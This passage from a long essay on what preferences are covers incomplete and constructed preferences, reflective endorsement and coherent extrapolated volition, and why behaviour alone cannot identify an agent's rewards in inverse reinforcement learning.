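where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the two gambles give to outcome x. If U contains a single function, this is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem again.

A student with two utility functions might value some small gifts as follows.

| Gift | First utility | Second utility |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Mug | 2 | 1 |
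| Chocolate bar | 1 | 2 |
| Pen | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Mug and chocolate bar | 3 | 3 |

The student prefers either gift to nothing, and both gifts to either one alone, but doesn't rank the mug against the chocolate bar. If she swaps only for something she prefers, she will keep whichever gift she starts with, as most students in Knetsch's experiment apparently would. She won't give up the chocolate bar even for the mug plus a coin worth 0.5 on both scales, because her second utility would fall from 2 to 1.5, so she isn't indifferent between the two gifts.

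She doesn't rank the pen against the mug or the chocolate bar either. But a coin toss between the mug and the chocolate bar is worth 1.5 on both scales, so she prefers the toss to the pen. Her preferences between gambles therefore contain information that her preferences between the gifts do not.

The theorem doesn't determine what she does if she has nothing and must take either the mug or the chocolate bar. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that people in this position may pick at random and so reverse their choice on another day. An observer who assumes complete preferences will then consider them irrational. This matters in practice because companies often train language models on people's choices between two answers, and those people usually have no way to say that they can't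 compare the two. Mandler (2025), in *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local*, describes such people more sympathetically, as thinking that several utility functions are reasonable ways to decide and reaching no overall judgement when these conflict.

Bernheim and Rangel's unambiguous choice relation also leaves pairs unranked, but it doesn't explain why. In the model with several utility functions, the student doesn't rank the mug against the chocolate bar because two things she cares about favor different options. This model also rules out more than the voting models do. If she prefers one option to another only when every utility function ranks it higher, her preferences can't form a cycle, however many functions there are.

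### Markets, people and a deal over pizza

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth used this idea to argue that many systems are better described as groups of subagents than as single agents. His main example was a financial market in which each trader has a utility function and refuses any deal that lowers it. Nobody can make a sure profit by leading the market through a cycle of trades, yet the market has no utility function of its own. The trades it will accept depend on how wealth is spread among the traders. That depends on past trades, which the traders will never agree to undo by giving their money back. Wentworth suspected that people are similar, with several competing wants that can each block a decision.

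Four years later Wentworth changed his mind, after an argument from another AI researcher, Nate Soares. *Why Not Subagents?*, which Wentworth wrote with David Lorell, explains the argument using the example of two friends, John and David, sharing a pizza.

| Utility for | Cheese | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

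Someone occasionally offers to replace John and David's pizza with a different one, and they accept only if both prefer it. John vetoes switching from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes switching from anchovy to pepperoni. But both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so they could gain from a deal in which John stops vetoing the first switch and David stops vetoing the second.

The deal may be unfair if one kind of offer is more common. Suppose that over 100 evenings, the friends would get 10 chances to go from mushroom to anchovy and 20 chances to go from anchovy to pepperoni. David would lose more anchovy pizzas than he gained. They can fix this with a coin toss that binds David to his side of the deal only half the time. On average they then gain 10 anchovy pizzas and lose 10, so the overall effect is to replace 10 mushroom pizzas with pepperoni, which leaves both friends better off. Wentworth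 and Lorell conclude that a group with gaps like these in its preferences has a reason to fill them, and that doing so makes it act like a single agent with one utility function.

They present this as a sketch, and it relies on strong assumptions. The friends must expect the same offers and be able to hold each other to the deal. They must also look ahead when they make the deal but not when they trade. If they always looked ahead, they wouldn't need the deal. They would know that an offer of pepperoni was coming, so they would take the anchovy now and swap it later, and their preferences between anchovy and the other two toppings could stay incomplete. If they couldn't foresee the offer even when making the deal, they wouldn't know that they were missing anything.

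Even if the argument works, it shows what a divided agent would gain by becoming united, and a person who would gain from a complete ranking may still not have one. The ranking that John and David end up with depends on how often strangers offer them anchovy and on a coin toss, so it would be odd to say that they had preferred things in that order all along.

### Building one ranking out of many

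Stuart Armstrong, who also works on AI safety, accepts that people's preferences are fragmentary and conflicting but wants to end up with a single utility function. The Future of Life Institute describes his plan as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which people supply the assumptions and the AI does most of the inferring. The plan starts from partial preferences, which *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* explains are simple judgements that A is better than B, each tied to the mental model the person was using at the time. A worker who thinks about next week and imagines feeling healthy has a partial preference for the apple. When he sees the Mars bar and imagines eating it, he has another for the Mars bar.

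People also have preferences about their preferences, such as wishing they cared less about sweets. Armstrong sorts partial preferences by level and combines them from the top down. Preferences at each level can change the procedure for combining the ones below it. The result is a utility function over complete histories of the world.

Armstrong says that we synthesise a person's utility function rather than discover it. I think "synthesise" is the right word, because a different procedure could produce a different function from the same partial preferences, and nothing in the person's head would show which was correct.

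### Choosing between bets and pricing them

Other researchers think that even partial preferences give people too much credit for having made up their minds beforehand. Their best evidence comes from the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who published *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* in 1971. They used pairs of bets like these:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average value |
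|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 99% to win $4 | 1% to lose $1 | $3.95 |
| Riskier | 33% to win $16 | 67% to lose $2 | $3.94 |

In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in each pair. Later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Every time they had chosen the safer bet, 127 students (73 percent) reversed their preference by putting a higher price on the riskier one. The opposite reversal was rare, and 144 students never made it.

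Suppose a student chooses the safer of two bets but prices it at $3.50 and the riskier one at $5. If the student prices them honestly, they think the riskier bet is as good as $5 and the safer bet is only as good as $3.50, yet they prefer the safer bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people think differently when pricing bets than when choosing between them. When they price a bet, they start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough for the odds. When they choose, they give the odds more weight.

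The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the students were careless or confused, and in 1979 they reported experiments designed to make the effect go away, but it persisted. With real money at stake, people who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one about 70 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent without real money. People who chose the riskier bet reversed only 13 percent of the time with real money. Lichtenstein and Slovic also found the pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

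If a student ranks the bets one way when choosing between them and the opposite way when pricing them, neither ranking is obviously the student's real preference. Slovic and others concluded that people often construct their preferences as they answer, using a method that depends on the question.

### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec tried to shift people's valuations with a number unrelated to the goods. They showed 55 business students six products, including computer accessories, wine and chocolates. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a dollar price and said whether they would buy each product at that price. The students then stated the most they would pay for each, knowing that they might have to buy at a price that depended on their answers.

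Students with higher digits offered much more. The table compares average offers from the fifth of students with the lowest digits and the fifth with the highest.

| Product | Lowest digits | Highest digits |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $9 | $26 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16 | $56 |
| Ordinary wine | $9 | $28 |
| Fine wine | $12 | $38 |

Yet more than 95 percent of the students offered more for the keyboard than for the trackball, and more for the fine wine than for the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues call this coherent arbitrariness. People don't know what a keyboard is worth to them, so an irrelevant number can set how much they offer. But they know they want it more than a trackball, and they keep their offers consistent with that.

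In another experiment, 132 students listened to an unpleasant noise through headphones and said how much they would need to be paid to hear it again. Before answering, some had considered a hypothetical payment of 10 cents and others a payment of 50 cents. The first group asked for about 40 cents on average and the second for about 60. Both groups asked for more when the noise would last longer.

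Attempts to repeat these results have had mixed success. Oscar Bergman and colleagues (2010) found a significant effect when they repeated the experiment with consumer goods, though it was weaker among people who did better on a test of cognitive ability. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) found very weak effects for similar goods and no significant effect for lotteries. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List (2014) repeated the noise experiment and found a smaller effect that they couldn't distinguish from zero. Konstantinos Ioannidis, Theo Offerman and Randolph Sloof (2020) used a large sample and found no effect on the price of a bottle of wine when people could plainly see that the number was random. In a meta-analysis of 53 studies, Lunzheng Li, Maniadis and Constantine Sedikides (2021) found a moderate average effect.

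So an arbitrary number can probably move some valuations, but usually by much less than the business students' offers suggest. The reversals between choosing and pricing better support the view that people construct their preferences. They are also harder to dismiss as uncertainty about money, because they change which of two bets a person ranks higher.

### Doing without preference satisfaction

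If people have no stable preferences, it is hard to judge a policy by how well it satisfies them. Robert Sugden, in *The Community of Advantage* (2018), proposes ranking sets of options instead of the individual options. Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, explains Sugden's opportunity criterion, under which people are better off whenever they keep all their old options and gain some new ones. By this criterion, a diner who could order only fish is better off if chicken becomes available, whether or not the diner has any settled view about chicken. Sugden thinks each person can see that having more options is in their interest, even if they expect to choose differently on different days.

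The criterion doesn't rank two menus when neither contains the other, so it can't compare a restaurant that serves fish and chicken with one that serves stew and pie. It also ranks thirty flavours of jam above two, even for the shopper who buys nothing when there are thirty. Sugden offers it as a standard for institutions, and it doesn't determine what the shopper prefers.

Thoma thinks Sugden gives up too soon. If people construct their preferences, they must construct them out of something, and she suggests they start from desires about features of the options, such as taste, health and cost. Bernheim holds a similar view. Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman object that if preferences don't exist before the choice, economists have nothing to judge the choice against. Thoma replies that they can judge it against these more basic desires. For example, a person who misreads a label may fail to get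 what they want even if they had no view about the product until they picked it up.

On this account, conflicting choices may just show that a person's desires are too vague to favour either option. Consistent choices suggest that one option is better however the person weighs things up. Thoma uses this to defend Bernheim and Rangel's method without assuming an inner rational agent. But the ranking then summarises the person's more basic desires, so an observer who wants to know what the person cares about would do better to study those desires.

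In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton make a related argument against the common assumption that an AI system is aligned with people if it satisfies their preferences. People build their preferences from values, norms and reasons, and a ranking leaves out most of what those contain. For example, someone may refuse to sell a friend's letters out of loyalty. An observer who records only that the person ranks the letters above the money won't know what they would do with the friend's photographs. Some values may also have no common scale, and then no single utility function represents them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. On this view, a theory of preference would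 cover only part of what an AI system needs to understand about people.

### Conflict or construction

Someone who thinks that people have several rankings can explain Lichtenstein and Slovic's results with two of them, one for choosing and one for pricing. The effect of the social security numbers is harder to explain this way, because a student who would have offered a different amount for each pair of digits might need dozens of rankings of keyboards against sums of money. That is a poor explanation by Kalai and colleagues' own test. It is much simpler to suppose that the student started from the number and adjusted it.

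The idea that preferences are constructed explains serious conflicts less convincingly. A woman who can't decide between a job abroad and staying near her parents may be torn for months before she has to choose, and may still feel drawn to the other option years later. She didn't invent these concerns to answer a question. Even the business students knew, whatever their digits, that they wanted the keyboard more than the trackball, so their wants were already partly settled.

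Much of the evidence fits a mixture of the two views, in which people have fairly stable concerns but decide how much each one matters only when they have to. The views then differ mainly about how much is left to decide. Very little is left when people choose between a keyboard and a trackball, but nearly everything may be left when they weigh an unfamiliar noise against a sum of money.

### The snack for a divided worker

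If the worker who switched snacks has two rankings, one puts the apple first and the other puts the Mars bar first. He follows the first when the snack is a week away and the second when it is in front of him. If a preference requires both rankings to agree, he prefers neither snack to the other. But someone who swaps only when both rankings favor the swap would have kept the apple he had asked for, and most of the people who asked for fruit didn't keep it. They may not have thought of the fruit as theirs yet, since nobody reminded them of it. If they did think of it as theirs, a vote in which the rankings' weights change as the snack gets closer describes them better than a rule of unanimity.

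If the worker constructs his preferences, he had none between the apple and the Mars bar until the experimenters asked. He then formed a preference for the apple, and a week later he formed one for the Mars bar. Each was his preference at the time, and there is no further question about which he preferred overall. His answers weren't arbitrary, though, because far more people switched away from fruit than towards it. The workers must therefore have built their preferences from much the same things.

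Sugden would bring the whole tray again next week. If the worker asked for a tray without chocolate to protect himself from temptation, that couldn't be an improvement under the opportunity criterion, because he would have fewer options.

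## Preferences as what the agent would endorse after reflection

On the last of the seven views, an agent prefers x to y if it would endorse ranking x above y after reflecting with better information and more time. A worker who has no settled ranking of an apple and a Mars bar might reach one if he thought for long enough, and on this view that ranking is his real preference even if he never does the thinking. Thaler and Sunstein also imagined a person without limits when they defined latent preferences, but they used the definition to find aims that mistakes hide, whereas here reflection may change the aims themselves.

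*Ideal advisor theories and personal CEV*, by Luke Muehlhauser and the pseudonymous crazy88, traces the idea at least as far back as the English philosopher Henry Sidgwick. In 1874 Sidgwick considered the proposal that a man's future good is what he would desire now if he accurately foresaw the consequences of everything he could do. Sidgwick and most of his successors wanted to define what is good for a person, and treating their definitions as accounts of what the person prefers is a further step.

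### From facts to an advisor

In 1979, the American philosopher Richard Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy. In this process, the person brings the relevant facts to mind, vividly and repeatedly, without praise, blame or pressure from anyone else. Suppose a student wants to be a surgeon only because she thinks her father would be proud of her. If she keeps reminding herself that he would be just as proud if she became a teacher, the desire should fade.

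Brandt limited the facts to those that logic, the available evidence and the science of the day could supply. Don Loeb, a critic discussed in Gwern's essay *Against utilitarianism*, objected that this makes a person's good depend too much on when they live. The implication is even odder for preferences, since a laboratory could change a smoker's preferences by publishing a finding he never read.

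A different problem is that a fully informed person may have no need to do things that the actual person has good reason to do. Someone who wants to see a film has a good reason to look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of that person already knows and wouldn't bother. Judging the actual person's reasons by what the informed version would do is an example of what philosophers call the conditional fallacy. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes the solution that the philosopher Peter Railton gave in 1986. Railton imagines giving a person, A, complete knowledge of himself and his circumstances, unlimited imagination and faultless reasoning about means and ends. The improved person, A+, then says "what he would want his non-idealized self A to want" if he were back in A's situation. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of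 milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. The improved Lonnie knows this and would want him to want clear fluids.

Michael Smith asks what a person's fully rational self would want the actual person to do. One of his examples is a squash player who has just lost badly and is furious. A fully rational version of him would walk over and shake the winner's hand. But if the real player gets that close, he will hit the winner, so his fully rational self would advise him to leave the court. For Smith, being fully rational also includes making one's desires fit together. This can add or remove basic desires, whereas Railton's advisor needs only better information and better reasoning about means.

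### Thinking that nobody has done

This view accommodates limited computation by letting an agent have preferences it has not yet worked out. The chess player prefers the mating move now, without having found it, because she would favour it if she worked out where it led. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes incomplete preferences that observation or logical inference could complete in exactly one way. A limited agent can have many preferences of this kind.

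Some AI researchers find this view attractive because they want a machine to help people who can't fully describe what they want. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but Yudkowsky says that his "volition" is box B, because he would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was.

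Yudkowsky applies the same idea to a harder case. Fred wants to kill Steve because he hates him, though he says he wants to protect other people. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing. He also hopes to become someone who hates nobody, and this hope would grow stronger over the years. If he hated less, his plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky therefore does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition, even though Fred has decided to do it.

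Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal for what an advanced AI should do for humanity as a whole, but it starts by extrapolating what each person wants. Yudkowsky describes the result with three rough measures. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Spread is how unpredictable it is, as when someone has a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is how much it contradicts itself, as when someone would reject the banana if they got it and complain if they didn't. So Yudkowsky doesn't assume that extrapolation always produces a definite preference.

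Paul Christiano gives a more compact definition in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, an essay on a website for technical explanations. For any possible world w,

U(w) = how good he would judge w to be after an idealised process of reflection.

Christiano says he doesn't know this function, but he can still define his preferences by it, just as a mathematician can refer to a digit of π that nobody has computed. To make the process precise, he has also proposed placing an accurate computer model of a person's brain in a simulated environment with enormous computing resources. The simulated person deliberates for as long as necessary, and the values they settle on are the answer. The definition doesn't require anyone to run the simulation, but the answer may depend on the details of the setup.

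### Lives that no advisor can compare

David Sobel argued in 1994 that no single advisor could know enough to compare all the lives open to a person. He thinks that one can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can make it impossible to experience another without bias. For example, if a person is choosing between life in a big city and life in a remote village, an advisor who has already lived in the city can't find out what the village is like for someone who has never known anything else.

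The advisor could live one life, forget it, live the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel replies that remembering a life from a new point of view may be very different from living it, so the advisor might still misjudge that life. The process might also drive the advisor insane.

Two replies question whether the advisor needs the experience. According to Gwern, Anton Tupa argued that an advisor could judge a life from accurate knowledge about it, without taking the point of view of the person living it. Yudkowsky, commenting on *Ideal advisor theories and personal CEV*, points out that someone addicted to heroin thinks heroin is an excellent idea. A person deciding whether to try it has no reason to defer to that judgement merely because it comes from experience.

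Muehlhauser and crazy88 suggest replacing the single advisor with a parliament. Its members are versions of the person who have developed in different ways, and they vote and make trades. No member has to remember more than one life, but no member can compare all the lives, and the outcome depends on which versions are included. Muehlhauser and crazy88 accept these limitations because they want an AI to estimate what is good for a person, and an imperfect estimate can still be useful. The limitations are harder to accept if the person's preferences are supposed to be whatever the parliament votes for.

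A better reply for this purpose, from a comment on *Against utilitarianism*, is that two lives are incomparable for a person if some well-informed versions of that person recommend one life and others recommend the other. This may be the right result for an example in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, where someone would have high standards for marriage and prefer being single if married, but would prefer being married if single. The advisor from each life recommends the other. Sobel's argument therefore shows that reflective preferences may have large gaps, but it doesn't affect choices between options the person knows well.

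### An advisor who has become someone else

Even a perfectly informed advisor might want things that mean nothing to the person it advises. *Review of "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good"* (Norlin, 1995) sets out this objection, which comes from the philosopher Connie Rosati. Suppose a woman upsets her friends by pointing out all their faults. Her advisor needs empathy, which she lacks, to understand how they feel. She may then care no more about the advisor's wishes than someone who hates chocolate cares what a chocolate-obsessed version of himself would order.

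Railton can answer the chocolate case, because his advisor says what to want given the tastes the person actually has. But the advisor must still decide what matters for that person, and empathy may have changed its view of this. Rosati also doubts that anyone could fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness. An advisor adaptable enough to appreciate both might have no personality of its own, and so no basis for preferring either.

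Norlin replies that Rosati's arguments affect only accounts that require full information. An account could instead appeal to what the woman would want if she knew everything she is capable of knowing. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends full information by counting people's ideals about what kind of person to be as part of what already motivates them. If the woman wishes she were kinder, an empathetic advisor's advice reflects something that already motivates her, but this reply doesn't help if she has no such wish.

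Yudkowsky thinks that people helping a friend should rarely go beyond what the friend would readily accept after hearing an explanation. He imagines far-future selves who value cheesecake enormously for reasons nobody alive can understand. He would let those selves stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but not make people fill their lives with cheesecake. This is a sensible precaution for an AI. It also suggests that the further an advisor has moved from the person, the less we can learn from its wishes about what the person prefers.

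### The order of the arguments

Reflection takes time, and what people think of one argument can affect how they respond to the next. Suppose Nadia is choosing between careers in music and nursing. She cares about enjoying her work and about being useful, and scores each career out of 10 on both. Music gets 10 for enjoyment and 4 for usefulness, and nursing gets the reverse. At first she weights the two equally, so each career averages 7.

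Nadia then hears two arguments. One is that she alone has to live her life from the inside, so she should give more weight to enjoying it. The other is that other people's pain is as real as her own, so she should give more weight to relieving it. An argument convinces her only if the consideration it appeals to already has a weight of at least 0.5 in her thinking. If it convinces her, she raises that weight to 0.8.

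| Order of arguments | Weight on enjoyment: start, after first, after second | Music | Nursing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment, then usefulness | 0.5, 0.8, 0.8 | 8.8 | 5.2 |
| Usefulness, then enjoyment | 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 | 5.2 | 8.8 |

The first argument Nadia hears convinces her, and she then gives the other consideration too little weight for the second argument to change her mind. She ends up preferring music in one case and nursing in the other, although she hears the same arguments in both and makes no factual or logical mistake. Hearing the arguments again doesn't change her preference.

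People need some standard for deciding how much an argument matters, and they have to take it from what they already care about. If reflection changes what Nadia cares about, it can change her standard too. This makes it hard to dismiss her as biased by appealing to an ideal reflector who would treat every argument equally. Presenting both arguments at once might leave the careers tied, but we would need a reason to trust this third procedure over the other two.

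Nadia could decide how she wants to reflect. Yudkowsky includes this in his definition, where volition is "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". If she already wants to hear the case for usefulness first, that may settle the order. If she has no view, she would have to reflect on how to reflect, and the order of the arguments could affect that reflection too.

The safest response is to attribute a preference to her only if every reasonable order leads to the same ranking. She then has no preference between music and nursing, but she may still prefer both to a dull, useless job. In Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky considers a similar problem, in which someone has circular preferences about pizza toppings. One way to help is to ask what this person would request after learning about the circle, much as some experiments show people their own inconsistencies.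 If the answer varies greatly with how the circle is explained, he suggests using something else instead, such as what the person would choose from all the toppings at once. That would settle which topping to give them, but it wouldn't show that they had preferred it all along.

### Choosing the improvements

Someone also has to decide which changes count as improvements. Yudkowsky gives the deliberately absurd example of replacing Fred with a potted plant, interpreting the waving of its leaves and calling the result Fred's volition. It is harder to say what makes a less absurd procedure the right one. Harsanyi, one of the economists who defended the view, wanted people to be in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice, which assumes that we know what rational choice is. Adding self-control also requires a judgment because, as Arbital's entry acknowledges, we would need to know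 which parts of a person should control the others.

David Enoch asks why we should improve people's judgements if those judgements are what make the answer true. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* quotes his comparison with a watch. We charge a watch's battery so that the watch shows the correct time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a weak battery could never make the watch wrong.

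A person's own aims can justify some corrections. Fred wants box A only because he thinks it contains the diamond he wants, so his own aim explains why we should correct his belief. People also often want to think more clearly or become kinder, and those wishes can justify further changes. But when a person has no view about an improvement, or doesn't want it, whoever adds it is relying on a value that isn't the person's own.

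### Describing a person or advising one

A claim about what someone would want after reflection can be purely descriptive. It can be true now that Lonnie would want clear fluids if he knew more, just as sugar is soluble even if nobody puts it in water. According to Zhuang's *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (2025), Railton thinks that non-moral values consist of natural facts that don't depend on anybody's opinion. Once we fully specify a process of reflection, its result is a matter of fact, but which process to specify is a normative question.

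Even when the process of reflection is fixed, its result may be a preference the person doesn't have yet. Imagine a woman who would give up meat if she spent a month reading about farming. She hasn't done that reading, and she is looking forward to a steak tonight. Saying that she prefers lentils would be misleading, because she would come to prefer them only after the reading.

The case is different if she already wants to eat whatever she would choose after studying the matter. The conclusion she would reach then has authority because of what she wants now. Christiano seems to have this attitude to his own reflection, and many people probably have it about some important decisions. For a limited agent without this attitude, the view works best when reflection only works out what the agent's current aims imply, as with Fred and the chess player.

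### The snack after reflection

The Amsterdam worker already knows what apples and Mars bars are like, so he doesn't need an advisor with impossible experiences, and he may not need many more facts. Brandt would have him think vividly and repeatedly about the pleasure of the chocolate and the effects of eating it every week. If he would then choose the apple whichever he thought about first, he prefers the apple and took the Mars bar against his preference. If he would decide that an afternoon chocolate bar is one of the small pleasures of working life, he prefers the Mars bar. If his choice would depend on the order, as Nadia's does, he has no reflective preference between them.

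Many of the workers felt they ought to stick to their earlier choice. This is some evidence that they would have preferred the apple on reflection, though they may only have wanted to keep their word to the experimenters. An advisor like Smith's might tell a worker to ask for a tray without chocolate, knowing that he tends to give in. Read and van Leeuwen's results don't show how many workers would have changed their minds again after thinking it over.

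## Can behaviour alone determine preferences?

Suppose an observer knew what one of the Amsterdam workers would take from any tray of snacks, at any hour, in any mood and after hearing any argument. If preferences only summarise choices, the observer would know all the worker's preferences, though some snacks might remain unranked. If preferences are whatever the best interpretation assigns, behaviour may also be enough, unless two interpretations are equally good. On most other views, preferences are one of several causes of behaviour. A different preference, combined with different errors, limits or beliefs, might have led to the same choices, so the observer needs some way to tell the combinations apart.

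### When the agent makes no errors

Even a perfectly rational agent leaves an observer with some doubt. Suppose Rosa can stay at home or drive to the beach, where she can swim or sunbathe. She plans perfectly, and gives anything that happens one step later 0.9 of its full weight. She might have either of these reward functions:

| Action | First reward function | Second reward function |
|---|---|---|
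| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Drive to the beach | −2 | 1.6 |
| Swim | 10 | 6 |
| Sunbathe | 4 | 0 |

Driving to the beach for a swim is worth −2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7 under the first and 1.6 + 0.9 × 6 = 7 under the second. Driving there to sunbathe is worth 1.6 under both. Rosa would therefore behave the same way under either, although she enjoys the drive only under the second.

The second reward function is a shaped version of the first. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described this kind of change in 1999. Take any function Φ that gives a number to each state, and set

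r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ × (the expected value of Φ(s′)),

where s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. In Rosa's case Φ is −4 at the beach and 0 everywhere else. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that shaping never changes the behaviour of an agent that plans correctly and follows the Boltzmann formula. It adds the same number, Φ(s), to the value of every action available in state s, and the agent's choices depend only on the differences between those values. The economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar established the converse in 2002. If two reward functions lead to the same choice probabilities in the same environment, with the same γ, then one is a shaped version of the other. An agent that always takes the best action reveals even less, because its choices never show how much better that action was.

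Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling all of Rosa's rewards doesn't change what she prefers. Shaping is also harmless if we only want to rank the outings she can have, since both columns put swimming first, sunbathing second and staying at home last. The columns differ over an outing she can't have, a drive with no beach at the end. If a flood closes the road halfway, Rosa stays at home under the first reward function and goes for a drive under the second.

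Watching Rosa after the flood would show which one she has. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved a general version of this in 2021, as Rawat and Rust report. An agent's behaviour in two environments that work differently enough determines its rewards up to a constant.

Economists who can observe only one environment usually set the reward of one action in each state in advance. Kang calls this a normalisation, not a restriction, while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Both descriptions fit Rosa's case. An observer who sets sunbathing at 0, when it is worth 4 to her, will arrive at the second column, which fits everything she does before the flood but wrongly predicts that she will go for a drive afterwards.

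### Any aim fits any behaviour

More environments helped because the observer knew that Rosa plans well. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an observer who doesn't know how the agent turns its aims into actions. It describes an agent by a planner p and a reward function R. The pair is compatible with the agent's policy π if p(R) = π, meaning that an agent with this planner and these rewards would do exactly what the real agent does. The paper also assumes that the observer already knows the whole policy, so there is nothing left to learn by watching.

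Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. The one-line proof is that, for any policy, there is a planner that ignores its reward function and always outputs that policy, so we can pair this planner with any reward function.

The smallest example has one situation and two actions. A worker can take an apple or a Mars bar, and takes the Mars bar. Here are five of the pairs that fit, with rewards between −1 and 1:

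| Pair | Apple | Mars bar | Planner | Worker prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempted | 0.9 | 0.6 | Doubles the Mars bar's reward, then takes the higher | Apple |
| Tempted, reversed | −0.9 | −0.6 | Doubles the Mars bar's reward, then takes the lower | Mars bar |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes the Mars bar whatever the rewards | Neither |
| Greedy | 0 | 1 | Takes the higher | Mars bar |
| Anti-greedy | 0 | −1 | Takes the lower | Apple |

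The tempted worker compares 1.2 with 0.9 and takes the Mars bar, although the apple is worth more to him. Reversing this pair of planner and rewards changes the sign of every reward and makes the planner look for the worst option instead of the best. The two changes cancel, so he still takes the Mars bar, but now it is worth more to him than the apple. Any pair compatible with the behaviour can be reversed in this way.

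Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three pairs degenerate. An observer can build them for any agent from its policy alone. For a longer policy, the greedy pair gives a reward of 1 to whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 to everything else, so under this pair the agent always wants to do what it does.

These differences matter to anyone who wants to help. A friend might have to bring the worker one snack with only this table to go by. One snack might be worth 1 and the other −1, so the wrong choice could leave the worker 2 worse off than the right one. Tossing a coin reduces the expected loss to 1, and no other method guarantees less. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem of this kind by Tom Everitt and colleagues: whatever policy a helper follows, there is some reward function for which the loss is at least half of the largest possible loss. In the reviews of *Occam's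 razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) published by NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, one reviewer said that this part of the argument adds little to Everitt's and that the real novelty was what came next.

### Why the simplest explanation isn't the right one

Scientists often have several theories that fit the same data, and they usually choose the simplest. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post by one of the paper's authors, gives an example from physics. Somebody could propose that invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. We reject this theory because it is needlessly complicated, but a physicist who used it would make the same predictions as one who used general relativity. Choosing the wrong theory of someone's preferences matters even when its predictions are right, because people act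 on what they think others prefer. A friend who accepts the wrong pair will predict the worker's choices perfectly and still bring him the wrong snack.

So it would be useful if the simplest pair were the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it. Running a compatible pair's planner on its reward function produces the agent's policy, so the pair's shortest program can't be much shorter than the policy's. Turning the policy into a degenerate pair takes only a few extra lines of code. Suppose the policy takes 10,000 bits, and converting in either direction takes 20. Every compatible pair then needs at least 9,980 bits, and the degenerate pairs need at most 10,020.

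The reversed pair is also hard to exclude. Adding two minus signs turns a program for the tempted worker into one for his reversed partner, or the reverse, so neither program can be much longer than the other.

These proofs apply only to programming languages in which the conversions are short. Somebody could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the pair they favour, which would make that pair the simplest of all. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but acknowledge that defining a reasonable language in general is an open problem.

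The exact difference in length also matters. Researchers who use simplicity as a guide usually halve a theory's starting probability for every extra bit, so a difference of 10 bits makes the simpler theory about 1,000 times as likely at the start. If the minus signs add that many bits, simplicity might favour the tempted worker over his reversed partner. The NeurIPS reviewer raised a similar worry about an earlier version of the proof and asked for an upper limit on the constant.

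The explanation that the worker is tempted would still have to be weighed against the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann call a pair reasonable if it matches human judgements about which behaviour is rational. They conjecture, but do not prove, that any reasonable pair is clearly more complex than the degenerate ones. A reasonable pair has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, it should account for why arbitrary numbers seem to shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

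Much of that detail is already in the policy, so the conjecture holds only if dividing the policy into aims and errors takes a lot of extra information. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people make this division differently. In one study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to Allais's questions, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If no division follows from the policy, a program has to specify which one to use.

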